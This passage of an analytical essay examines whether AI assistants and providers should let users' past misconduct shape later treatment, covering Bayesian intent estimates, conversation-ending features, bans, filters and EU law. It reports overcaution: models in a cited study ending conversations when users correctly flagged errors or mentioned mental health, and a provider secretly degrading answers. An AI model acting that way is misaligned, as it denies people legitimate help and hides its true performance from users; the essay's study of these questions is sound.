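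A user who has already invented a profession to get restricted help may well do it again when it would be useful. If half of such users who are not nurses would falsely claim to be one, and half of those who are nurses would say so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the claim is no evidence that the user is a nurse.

A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. The assistant should then answer as if the user had not mentioned a job, as it would for any stranger who gave no reason. The lie doesn't justify giving the user less than that. If the lie was part of an attempt to get forbidden help, the flag for that attempt already covers it, and also treating it as proof of bad character would count it twice. This assumes that the assistant has good evidence of a lie, which it lacked in March.

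Insults are much weaker evidence of dangerous intent. Suppose that 12% of malicious users have insulted the assistant at some point, and 10% of harmless ones. The ratio is 1.2, so a past insult raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 1.2%. The ratio could even be below 1 if malicious users take care to stay polite. An insult would change the assistant's answer to a question about chemicals only if the request were already almost exactly at the threshold.

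A threat against a real person is different from abuse of the assistant, even when the two appear together. Someone who writes that they want to poison a neighbour may use a later answer to do it. Recording the threat as "abuse" would put it in the same category as calling the assistant useless.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules compare

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave, advises extra caution on "related tasks" once a user has clearly shown malicious intent. This agrees with the calculations that caution requires clear evidence and should apply only to tasks where the intent could do harm, which excludes the cover letter.

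They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. So many people write to Claude that its decisions work more like policies. One of their examples is close to the April question. If 1,000 people asked which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most would be curious or concerned about safety. Claude can probably tell them what not to mix and why, because the information is easy to find and assuming the worst would insult the people with good reasons. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

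The exercise applies Bayes' rule using numbers of people instead of percentages. To account for a user's record, Claude can imagine 1,000 users who all sent the pesticide question and all have the same flag. About 170 of them would be malicious and 830 harmless. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that when Claude declines a request that is almost always benign, it can acknowledge that the user is probably not malicious. In the pesticide example, that would be true even of a flagged user.

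The refusal threshold also fits what they write about extreme cases. They think some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. By the formula, that is right when the harm is about 1,000 times, or a million times, the benefit. They think other tasks would be fine even if most people asking meant ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The formula gives the same result as long as the harm is sufficiently smaller than the benefit.

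The formula counts only harm, but Askell and Carlsmith also count responsibility. They argue that if a user gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the result shifts to that user, and Claude has behaved reasonably if it made sensible use of what it knew. This makes it easier to accept an unverified claim from a stranger. The argument is weaker once the assistant knows that the user has lied for the same purpose before, because relying on the new claim is then less sensible. Shifting responsibility to the user also doesn't reduce the harm to a third person.

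In another of Askell and Carlsmith's examples, a user asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister. Claude should refuse, and it may stay wary "for the remainder of the interaction", even if the user then calls it a joke or changes the subject. This wariness extends beyond related tasks, which makes sense after an explicit threat against a specific person, but the permission covers only the interaction in which the user made the threat. In this passage, Askell and Carlsmith don't say whether Claude may still be wary in a conversation a month later.

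They do give a reason not to carry too much suspicion forward. They write that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, so it need not act as though nothing else could stop a harmful user. Suppose that other safeguards would stop half of the harm from misuse of the pesticide answer. In the formula, *H* falls from 9*B* to 4.5*B*, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. A user with one flag and a 17% chance of being malicious now gets the full answer.

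OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), starts from a similar presumption. Under the October 2025 edition, the assistant should assume the best intentions when a request has both acceptable and unacceptable readings. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods gets an answer, although a thief could ask the same thing. OpenAI handles any misuse that follows under its usage policies, which may lead to action against the account. The company has since updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on intent, although both updates included minor edits that the notes do not describe.

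The presumption ends when the user indicates an illicit purpose. The assistant should then refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another context. In OpenAI's example, a user who wants to build a spherical bomb asks for the volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre, so as to buy enough explosives. The formula is in school textbooks, so answering would add almost no harm, and the refusal threshold would allow it. OpenAI says the assistant should still refuse, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

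This reason depends on what the user has said in connection with the request, so it is much weaker when the user only has a record. If the same user asks for help with a child's geometry homework a month later, the assistant endorses nothing by working out the volume of a sphere. But if the user refers back to the bomb, that purpose is part of the new request and the assistant should refuse. Neither answer depends on a general judgement of the user's character.

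OpenAI also tells the assistant never to ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Bayes' rule supports this. Almost everyone, malicious or not, can give an innocent reason when asked, so the reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly affect the decision. The assistant can still ask the April user why they want to know about storing cleaning products if the purpose is to improve the answer, and if it would give the basic safety advice whatever the user replied. A parent with a toddler needs to hear about high shelves and child locks, and someone who runs a cleaning business needs to know how to store larger quantities.

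As evidence of intent, a flag from an earlier conversation falls somewhere between an ambiguous request and a stated purpose. OpenAI says the assistant should consider a user's history, where available, when interpreting instructions, so a record could affect how the assistant reads a new request. But a flag that leaves an 83% chance that the user is harmless is much weaker evidence than a stated illicit purpose. An assistant that treated them the same way would refuse five harmless people for every malicious one, even when the answer could do very little damage.

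## Ending an abusive conversation and starting afresh

After an assistant refuses a request, the user can keep repeating it or insulting the assistant, and the model has to answer every message. A *conversation-ending feature* lets the model close the conversation to further messages. Because this deals with the misconduct immediately, a record of it might be unnecessary.

### From Bing Chat to Claude

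Microsoft's Bing Chat, launched in 2023, could end a conversation in two ways, according to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025). An automated classifier could end it, and Bing's instructions also told the model to do so whenever it was in a confrontation with the user or the exchange became tense. Users complained that this happened too often, probably because Microsoft used the endings mainly to avoid controversial output. Under such a broad instruction, the model could end the conversation even when the user had correctly pointed out an error.

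Anthropic announced its own version on 15 August 2025, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer chat apps. It built the feature mainly for the model's sake. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the company is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, that is, whether its interests matter in their own right. The company was looking for easy ways to protect those interests in case they matter.

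The idea came partly from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's stated preferences and behavior before its release. The model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, such as writing sexual content about children or helping with terrorism. It showed apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations when simulations allowed it. Most of this happened when users persisted after several refusals. These results don't show that the model felt anything, since a model trained to refuse such requests might well report disliking them.

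Anthropic's rules for the feature follow the same pattern. Claude first refuses and tries several times to redirect the conversation. It may end the conversation only if those attempts have failed and there is no real hope of a productive exchange. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues report also require Claude to warn the user explicitly first. The user in the invented March conversation insulted the assistant once and left, so Claude would have had no reason to use the feature.

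Claude can also end a conversation at the user's request, after checking that the user understands this is permanent, so an ended conversation is not in itself evidence of misconduct. If a log entry records only "Claude ended this chat", the reason could be persistent abuse or a user who wanted to see the feature work.

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. If a user talks about suicide, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point them towards helplines, professionals, friends or family, which it can't do in a closed chat. An abusive user could exploit this exception by pretending to be in danger. That would prolong the abuse, but ending the conversation by mistake could do more harm by cutting off someone in a crisis.

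### What the user can still do

After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it. They can still open a new chat immediately, use their other conversations and send Anthropic feedback. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue in a new branch. Anthropic kept this option so that people would not lose important long-running conversations.

Editing also removes the misconduct from the model's input. If a user becomes abusive in the seventh message and Claude ends the conversation after the tenth, the user can go back and rewrite the seventh. The model then receives the first six messages and the new one, without the insults or the warning. This lets a user who lost their temper over a tax return resume the work where it was going well, but it also lets a user seeking forbidden help return to the point just before the refusal and try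 different wording. Users could already edit messages before Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations, and that ability doesn't prevent these retries.

### Which assistants can end a conversation in late 2026

The two models that first had the feature are no longer in the Claude app. Anthropic's *Release notes* record their removal in January 2026, and the entries from October 2025 to early November 2026 do not mention conversation endings. Askell and Carlsmith write that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai, but do not name the models.

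Anthropic has changed the guidance on abusive users in its published system prompts several times. As Willison noted, the November 2025 prompt for Opus 4.5 allowed Claude to "insist on kindness and dignity" from rude users. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, instructed Claude to stay helpful under abuse without becoming submissive, and the passage did not mention ending the chat. The prompt for Claude Fable 5, released in June, allowed Claude to end the conversation after a single warning if it was being mistreated. That passage covered users who were merely "unkind", whereas the 2025 announcement had described extreme cases.

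The Fable 5.1 prompt dropped the passage in September. However, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked the model about the feature, and it described rules much like those of 2025. It said they came from a separate block of instructions that Anthropic does not publish. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but the close match suggests that the feature still existed. A published prompt therefore can't show that a model lacks the feature.

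The 2025 announcement covered only the consumer chat apps. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in three long interviews the model was consistently concerned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had no way to end a conversation.

Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. It gave no figures at the time and does not appear to have published any since. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to get Claude to end a conversation, but Claude kept chatting. A single attempt is little evidence of how often Claude ends conversations, though the result fits the rule that it does so only as a last resort.

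Few other assistants seem to have an equivalent. In their 2025 review of earlier products, Ensign and colleagues mention only Bing Chat and Auren/Seren, a paid personal-growth app built on Claude. Its model can block a user from all conversations, either permanently or for a period it chooses. Permanent blocks usually followed abuse or serious breaches of the app's terms. Unlike an ending in Claude, a block continues after the conversation, so the app has to keep a record of it even if the model never receives that record.

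### When models choose to leave

Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, also tested what models do when they can leave a conversation. They tested three ways of leaving: calling a software tool, writing a set phrase, and answering a question, inserted by the researchers, about whether the model wanted to continue.

Researchers took real conversations between people and older ChatGPT models and had three openly available models respond to every user message. Depending on the model and method, the responding model exited at least once in 0.28% to 32% of conversations.

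These figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The models were continuing conversations that another model had begun, which in separate tests raised exit rates by up to four times. The inserted question also had a false positive rate of 22%. Allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations. Changing the method also changed which messages led a model to leave, so an exit depends on the model and how it was given the option, as well as on the user.

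To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages based on the situations in which models had left conversations. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones. About 90% of the messages requested something harmful. Because each test is a single message, BailBench leaves out jailbreaks, repeated requests and abusive users. It therefore provides little evidence about the situations Anthropic's feature was built for.

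Ensign and colleagues give examples of models leaving for reasons that were unfair to the user, but the 22% rate doesn't measure how often this happened because it concerns the inserted question. Qwen2.5-7B left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes. Models also left when people wrote in capital letters, discussed writer's block or mentioned mental health problems. Some left discussions of normal bodily functions, which could make users feel ashamed for no reason. The mental health cases show why Anthropic's exception for people in danger matters.

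Other models also often left the conversation when the transcript contained a stock refusal from GPT-4, and the researchers could not explain why. If this happens more widely, an assistant's own refusal could make it more likely to leave later, whatever the user does in between. A memory that quoted old refusals might have the same effect in a new chat, although this is speculation.

Jailbreaks made two Qwen models less likely to refuse but more likely to leave. The researchers estimated that, with some jailbreaks, the models would leave without having refused in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0–2% normally. The estimate is rough because, for two of the methods, the researchers multiplied separately measured rates of not refusing and of leaving. Even so, letting a model leave might stop some jailbreaks that get past a refusal. Anthropic's last-resort rule largely rules out this use, since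 a model that is complying with a jailbreak will not be trying to redirect the user.

Exits would also be a poor basis for misconduct records. If every exit created a record, and a model left 0.06% of conversations, the chance that someone with 200 conversations had at least one record would be

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^200 ≈ 11%

If a model had a 7% chance of ending each conversation, a user would almost certainly get a record over many conversations. This calculation assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, but the ones a model ends probably cluster among certain users and topics. Claude's rules should also lead it to end far fewer conversations than it would if it could choose freely. Even so, a record would need to describe what the user did, not just that a model ended the conversation.

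### A response that ends with the conversation

Ending a conversation fits the conditions for trust calibration well. It stops the abuse, the user loses one conversation, and the assistant has no reason to treat them worse in the next. The assistant also warns the user first, so they know what is wrong while they can still change it. If the March user had kept insulting the assistant until it ended the conversation, the April cover letter would have been just as good.

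Anthropic also limits some other kinds of caution to a single conversation, so they end when the user opens a new chat. Willison found that Fable 5.1's prompt tells Claude to keep declining reworded requests for song lyrics "for the rest of that conversation" once it has declined to reproduce them. Opus 4.7's prompt requires extreme caution about later requests in the same conversation once Claude has refused one on child-safety grounds.

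Letting a user start afresh does little harm after insults or requests for song lyrics, but it matters more when someone can split a dangerous task into steps. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to judge requests for help with weapons by the whole conversation taken together. If a user asks for half the steps in one chat and the rest in another, a model without memory sees only half the plan in each. A fresh start is therefore a better response to abuse than to attempts to get dangerous help, which may justify stricter filters or a ban.

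Claude's memory feature has also made it less clear that ending a conversation leaves the user's other conversations unaffected. Anthropic made that commitment in 2025, two months before it began giving individual subscribers the feature. It extended the feature to free users in March 2026, and since July Claude has been able to update its memory during a conversation. The 2025 announcement doesn't settle whether Claude may save a note about the abuse before closing the chat. If it can, Claude may still distrust the user in the next conversation. To keep the fresh start, the software could block new memories about the user's conduct once Claude has given its warning, and delete any it saved earlier in the exchange.

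### Would the model's welfare justify remembering abuse?

A fresh start also lets the same user abuse the assistant again a minute later. If abuse is bad for the model, this weakens the feature's protection. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing, and a boundary that disappears with each new chat achieves little. A receptionist who gets a call from the same abusive person every morning does not have to begin each call with unlimited patience. If the assistant remembered the abuse, it could likewise end later conversations sooner.

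In an invented example, a user opens ten chats in one evening, and the assistant ends each one after six abusive messages, so it receives 60 in all. If a record of the first chat lets the assistant warn the user after one abusive message in each later chat and leave after two, the total falls to 24. If the provider instead blocks the account for the rest of the evening after the assistant has ended three chats, the total is 18, and the model needs no memory of the user.

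Let *w* be the probability that abuse harms the model, and *h* the harm per message if it does. The expected harm is 60*wh* with no further measures, 24*wh* with memory and 18*wh* with the block. Since *w* is a factor in all three, a higher estimate of it does not make memory better than the block at protecting the model.

The value of *w* does affect how much inconvenience to users the protection is worth. The block would stop the user from getting help with a cover letter that evening. With a memory instead, the user could get that help, but the assistant might be colder to them, perhaps for months. A temporary block is easier to justify because the user knows about it and it ends by itself.

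Nobody has a reliable way to estimate *w*. In the interviews summarised in *Section 5*, Mythos Preview put the probability that it is a *moral patient*, a being with moral status, at 5–40%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 gave a figure of 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. When Opus 5 could read internal documents and a draft of Anthropic's report on it, its estimate fell to 15–35%. Mowshowitz suspects that the documents biased the answer. Whatever the reason, an answer that changes this much depending on what the model can read is poor evidence of moral status. The probability that a model is a moral patient also differs from *w*, because a model could be a moral patient without being harmed by insults.

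Anthropic's case for letting the model end abusive conversations depends on how little it disrupts users. If almost no one notices, even a small chance that it protects the model may justify it. That argument is much weaker for a lasting record of misconduct, which could affect people who come back with ordinary requests.

It is also unclear whether remembering abuse would be good for the model. Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude can lack persistent memory and run as many instances at once, and they encourage it not to assume that human ideas about memory and continuity apply to it. If each conversation involves a separate subject, the subject in a new chat has no past abuse to recover from, and a note about earlier abuse would bring it into a conversation that would otherwise have none. If the same subject exists across all of Claude's conversations, the total amount of abuse from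 everyone may be what matters, and a provider can reduce that without giving the model a memory of any particular user.

On either view, comparing the assistant with a human victim can be misleading, because a stateless assistant keeps no memory of the abuse after the conversation ends. People usually can't choose to forget abuse, but remembering it at least helps them avoid more.

The software could provide much of the benefit without keeping the abuse in the assistant's memory. It could count past endings for abuse, leave the count out of the model's input until the user becomes abusive again, and then add a note that the model may end the conversation after one warning. In the invented example, this would also reduce the total to 24 messages, and the user could still get a cover letter from a model that had no information about the earlier chats. The count would have to exclude endings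 that the user requested. It could still be unfair on a shared account, where a relative who was rude for the first time would get less leeway than a new user, but that relative could open a new chat straight away.

As another option, Ensign and colleagues suggest letting the model stay silent without closing the conversation. It could ignore a run of insults and respond again once the user calmed down or changed the subject. This would need no record, and the user could repair the conversation without starting a new one. But silence could harm someone in a crisis as much as ending the conversation would, so the exception for people in danger would have to apply here too.

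## Recording misconduct at the account level

Ending a conversation stops abuse, but someone who wants dangerous help can try again in a new chat. Only a record that outlasts the conversation can connect the attempts, and the provider can keep one without showing it to the model. *Account-level enforcement* means the warnings, stricter filters, suspensions and bans that the provider applies to an account based on that record.

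### From a flagged message to a ban

The first stage is automatic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes *classifiers*, Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor one conversation at once. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with blocklists and hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

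According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review what the company's software flags. They read the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behaviour over time, because software can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation or decide that the user broke the rules. The document is mainly about violence, so other kinds of flag may get less attention.

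If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. For lesser violations, it may start with a warning. OpenAI's help page on account warnings lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the possible reasons, so a user can get a warning for a failed jailbreak attempt. Further violations may lead to more restrictions or permanent closure of the account. OpenAI can also suspend an account temporarily. Users can ask for a review of any of these decisions.

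Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its rules, and may ban an account after repeated violations. Banned users can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on what they did.

In the invented March case, a classifier would probably flag the requests for the hazardous chemical. The provider would find the false claim to be an industrial chemist as hard to check as the assistant did. The insult might not enter the file. OpenAI lists harassment as a reason for a warning, but doesn't say whether insulting ChatGPT counts.

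### Stricter filters for repeat violators

As a step between a warning and a ban, a provider can leave the account open but scan it more closely. Anthropic's ordinary safety filters may block a response when a detection model flags the user's prompt as harmful. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may also temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters", which make the detection models more sensitive, to users who repeatedly violate its policies. Anthropic removes the enhanced filters after a period with few or no violations, but doesn't say how long that period is. It acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

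Bayes' rule supports using a more sensitive filter for flagged users. In the earlier pesticide example, the odds that a sender was malicious were 1 to 99 for a stranger and 20 to 99 for someone with a flag. Suppose a filter should block a message only when the sender is more likely malicious than not. For it to block a stranger's message, a malicious user must be more than 99 times as likely as a harmless one to send that message. For a flagged user, the threshold is only about 5 times. A more sensitive filter makes this adjustment without the model receiving any record.

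The adjustment is justified only for requests related to the earlier violations. Anthropic doesn't say on its page whether the extra sensitivity applies to every subject. If it does, the April user's question about storing cleaning products could trip a filter that was made more sensitive because of unrelated violations. The user would then suffer from overgeneralization even though the model had no record of those violations.

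Removing the filters fairly is also harder than it looks, because a more sensitive filter makes more mistakes. Suppose the ordinary filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, the enhanced one flags one in 100, and a harmless user sends 200 messages a month. If each message carries the same independent risk, the user's chance of getting through a month without a flag is

0.999^200 ≈ 82% with the ordinary filter

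0.99^200 ≈ 13% with the enhanced filter

A rule that required a month without violations would therefore keep most harmless users under the enhanced filter, because that filter would wrongly flag some of their messages. Anthropic reduces this problem by tolerating a few violations. A provider could go further and count only the messages that the ordinary filter would also flag.

OpenAI's closest equivalent applies to computer security. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers developers who build on its most capable models in this field. It says OpenAI may revoke access for seven days once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. A developer who needs access back sooner can contact support. OpenAI admits that it is still calibrating the system, which may flag legitimate security work.

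These checks can also lead to sanctions on people who did nothing wrong. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can send a separate identifier for each of its users. If it does, OpenAI may revoke access for a single user, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access over one customer's misconduct. Meeting the sixth condition for trust calibration, that caution should not extend to other users, therefore depends on whether the company sends identifiers, which the affected customers never see.

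### Checking who the user is

Security researchers are especially hard to handle with account flags because they routinely make the same requests as attackers. In early 2026, OpenAI dealt with this by sending high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company also planned to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases. Checking individual requests requires no record of the user, but it can't detect a pattern that builds up over many requests.

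The scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, has since become more elaborate. For each application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risks. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that verification includes a government identity document and signals such as the condition of the user's device. Individual users also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Approval at the Daybreak Blue level covers only a named person or service, project and product. Access to the more specialised models, under Daybreak Red, needs separate approval.

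Through verification, the provider can check a claim about a user's job, which the assistant can't do, and apply the result to every later conversation. This helps an honest tester much more than removing a few flags, because the tester's work would trigger new ones the next day.

Verification also burdens harmless people. A student may have no paid plan, and a researcher may reasonably object to handing over a passport to ask about software. A provider should therefore treat missing verification as missing information, not as a mark against the user. Verified people can misuse a model too, so approval should expand what they can ask for only in the field the provider has reviewed.

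### What the ban figures show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The table compares these figures with those for the two earlier periods, from Anthropic (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and with those in the July 2026 update of the 2026 report.

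| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 3.3% figure covers only the users who appealed, about one in 28 of those banned in that period, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistakes. Some innocent people don't bother to appeal or just open another account, while some guilty people appeal because they lose nothing by trying.

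The number of successful appeals doesn't show how many bans were mistaken. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 1,700 mistakes, or 0.12% of its bans. If only one in 20 appealed, and all of those won, it made 34,000 mistakes, or 2.3%. Anthropic would have published the same numbers in both cases. The true figure could also be higher if reviewers upheld wrongful bans, or lower if they let some guilty users back in.

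A provider could estimate the share of bans that are mistaken by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. This share differs from the rate at which harmless users are falsely flagged. Calculating that rate requires the total number of harmless users and the number falsely flagged, including those who received only a warning or a stricter filter.

Anthropic bans accounts for reasons other than misconduct towards the assistant, such as being created from a country it doesn't serve or breaking its terms of service in other ways. If software copied "previously banned" into the assistant's memory without the reason, a person who had never sent a harmful message could have a misconduct record because of where they signed up.

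This also makes the jump in 2026 hard to interpret. Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and the share of successful appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change or break the bans down by reason. Its detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have banned a different mix of accounts. The 2025 pages described bans for violating the Usage Policy, whereas both 2026 pages also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. One operator can control thousands of accounts, so the 11.4 million bans may involve far fewer people.

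### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canadian police said that in February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

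OpenAI gave its side in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that staff then considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before contacting police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to tell the police. This summary is second-hand, but it agrees with O'Leary that people as well as software had looked at the case.

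The detection system found the perpetrator's first account and OpenAI banned it, but the record didn't include a second ChatGPT account, which O'Leary disclosed. OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the perpetrator's name became public. The letter doesn't include the account's contents or when it was opened, so we can't tell whether finding it sooner would have changed anything. Giving the model access to the first account's record would not have solved this, because the software would first have had to connect the two accounts.

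An account file is also limited to what a person does on the service. O'Leary acknowledged that someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to ChatGPT. A ban stops the person from using the account to prepare an attack, but it ends the provider's view of that account and doesn't make the person less dangerous elsewhere.

OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting police more flexible, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger the automated system. By April, OpenAI said its bans could extend to a user's other accounts and described steps to stop the user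 from opening new ones.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told reporters that this was "cold comfort" to the families. He argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds for reporting and called for a national minimum standard (CP24, 2026).

A looser threshold will also report more harmless people to the police. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 accounts banned for violent content belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 of the accounts, including 5 of the attackers. A looser one refers 900, including 9 attackers. The looser rule finds 4 more attackers but reports 846 more people who would have hurt no one. Whether that is worth it depends greatly on whether the police respond with a quiet background check or with armed officers at the door. We can't decide how many harmless people a threshold should catch from one case that we examine because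 it ended terribly.

### Telling the user about a restriction

Appeals help only users who know they have been restricted. A ban is obvious, but a stricter filter or a switch to a weaker model may not be. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the model's 319-page *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that the company intended to make these answers subtly worse without telling the user. Critics objected that researchers could no longer rely on their tests of the model or tell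 whether a poor answer was the best it could do.

The type of request triggered these measures, so a new user with a clean account would have received the same weakened answer as someone with ten earlier violations. But the provider did secretly reduce the quality of its help, and a provider could do the same to users with a misconduct record.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for its secrecy. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower and would wrongly affect very few people. The company concluded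 that secrecy had been "the wrong tradeoff".

The argument about probing is partly right, and it applies to account records too. A malicious user who receives a warning learns that the provider has noticed the misconduct, and may open a new account. But the provider can tell the user that the account is restricted, which rule they broke and when it will review the restriction, without explaining what the classifier detected.

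The claim about false positives is weaker, because secrecy makes them harder to find. Fable 5's filters were visible, so when the Understanding AI reporter asked "What is protein?", the reporter could see the model switch to a weaker one. A day later the same question got a normal answer. If the switch had been invisible, the reporter would have seen only a slightly worse paragraph about protein and would not have known there was a mistake to report. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

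A hidden restriction based on a user's history would be harder still to detect. Researchers can look for a restriction on certain requests by sending the same requests to several models and comparing the answers. If the restriction applied only to accounts with a past violation, tests from accounts without one would not reveal it. The affected user would notice only that the assistant was not as good as other people said.

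### Complaints and suspensions in EU law

Companies mostly write their own rules on warnings and appeals, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets some requirements for online services. Article 20 requires online platforms to give users free access to an electronic complaints system for at least six months after a decision (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). According to *Obligations for providers of online platforms*, by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, Article 23 provides for suspending people who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period.

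Both articles come close to what a fair account-level system needs, but they probably don't cover an ordinary chatbot ban. They apply to *online platforms*, which the DSA defines as services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks. A failed jailbreak attempt in a private chat is not made public. It often involves no clearly illegal content either, so Article 23 would be a poor fit even if it covered chatbots.

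On 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine" and that Reddit and Roblox were very large platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce certain risks from the service, including risks to users' fundamental rights. Wrongful bans could perhaps be relevant to that assessment. But designation as a search engine does not impose the duties in Articles 20 and 23 of the Act.

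How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is also unclear. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function may never be designated separately, but they think it could still fall within OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system". Anthropic likewise treats only some features of Claude's consumer service as covered by the DSA.

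Outside review of bans is also limited. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the DSA, hears disputes over suspended accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but it covers no chatbot (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI bans over a private chat therefore depends mainly on the company's own appeals process, unless data protection law gives them another way to challenge the ban.

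### Should the model see the account file?

There are good reasons to keep the provider's record away from the model. The provider can apply one threshold to everyone, whereas a model that receives a vague note may react differently each time. Staff can review the record, users can appeal it, and a correction made once applies everywhere. A note that never enters the model's input also can't make the April cover letter worse.

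These advantages depend on the provider reviewing cases carefully. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user says the company banned them for "cyber abuse" and rejected their appeal with a standard message. They say they recruit security staff and had been pasting in the CVs of people who test systems by attacking them. Nobody has verified the story, but the mistake is plausible, because a CV full of hacking terms looks suspicious when read without the accompanying request to screen job applicants.

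The provider is not a neutral judge either, because it writes the rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeal. Some of its rules protect its business. For example, Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and breaking that rule is little evidence of whether someone would misuse medical information. Butler's warning about passing sentence in one's own case applies to companies at least as well as to assistants.

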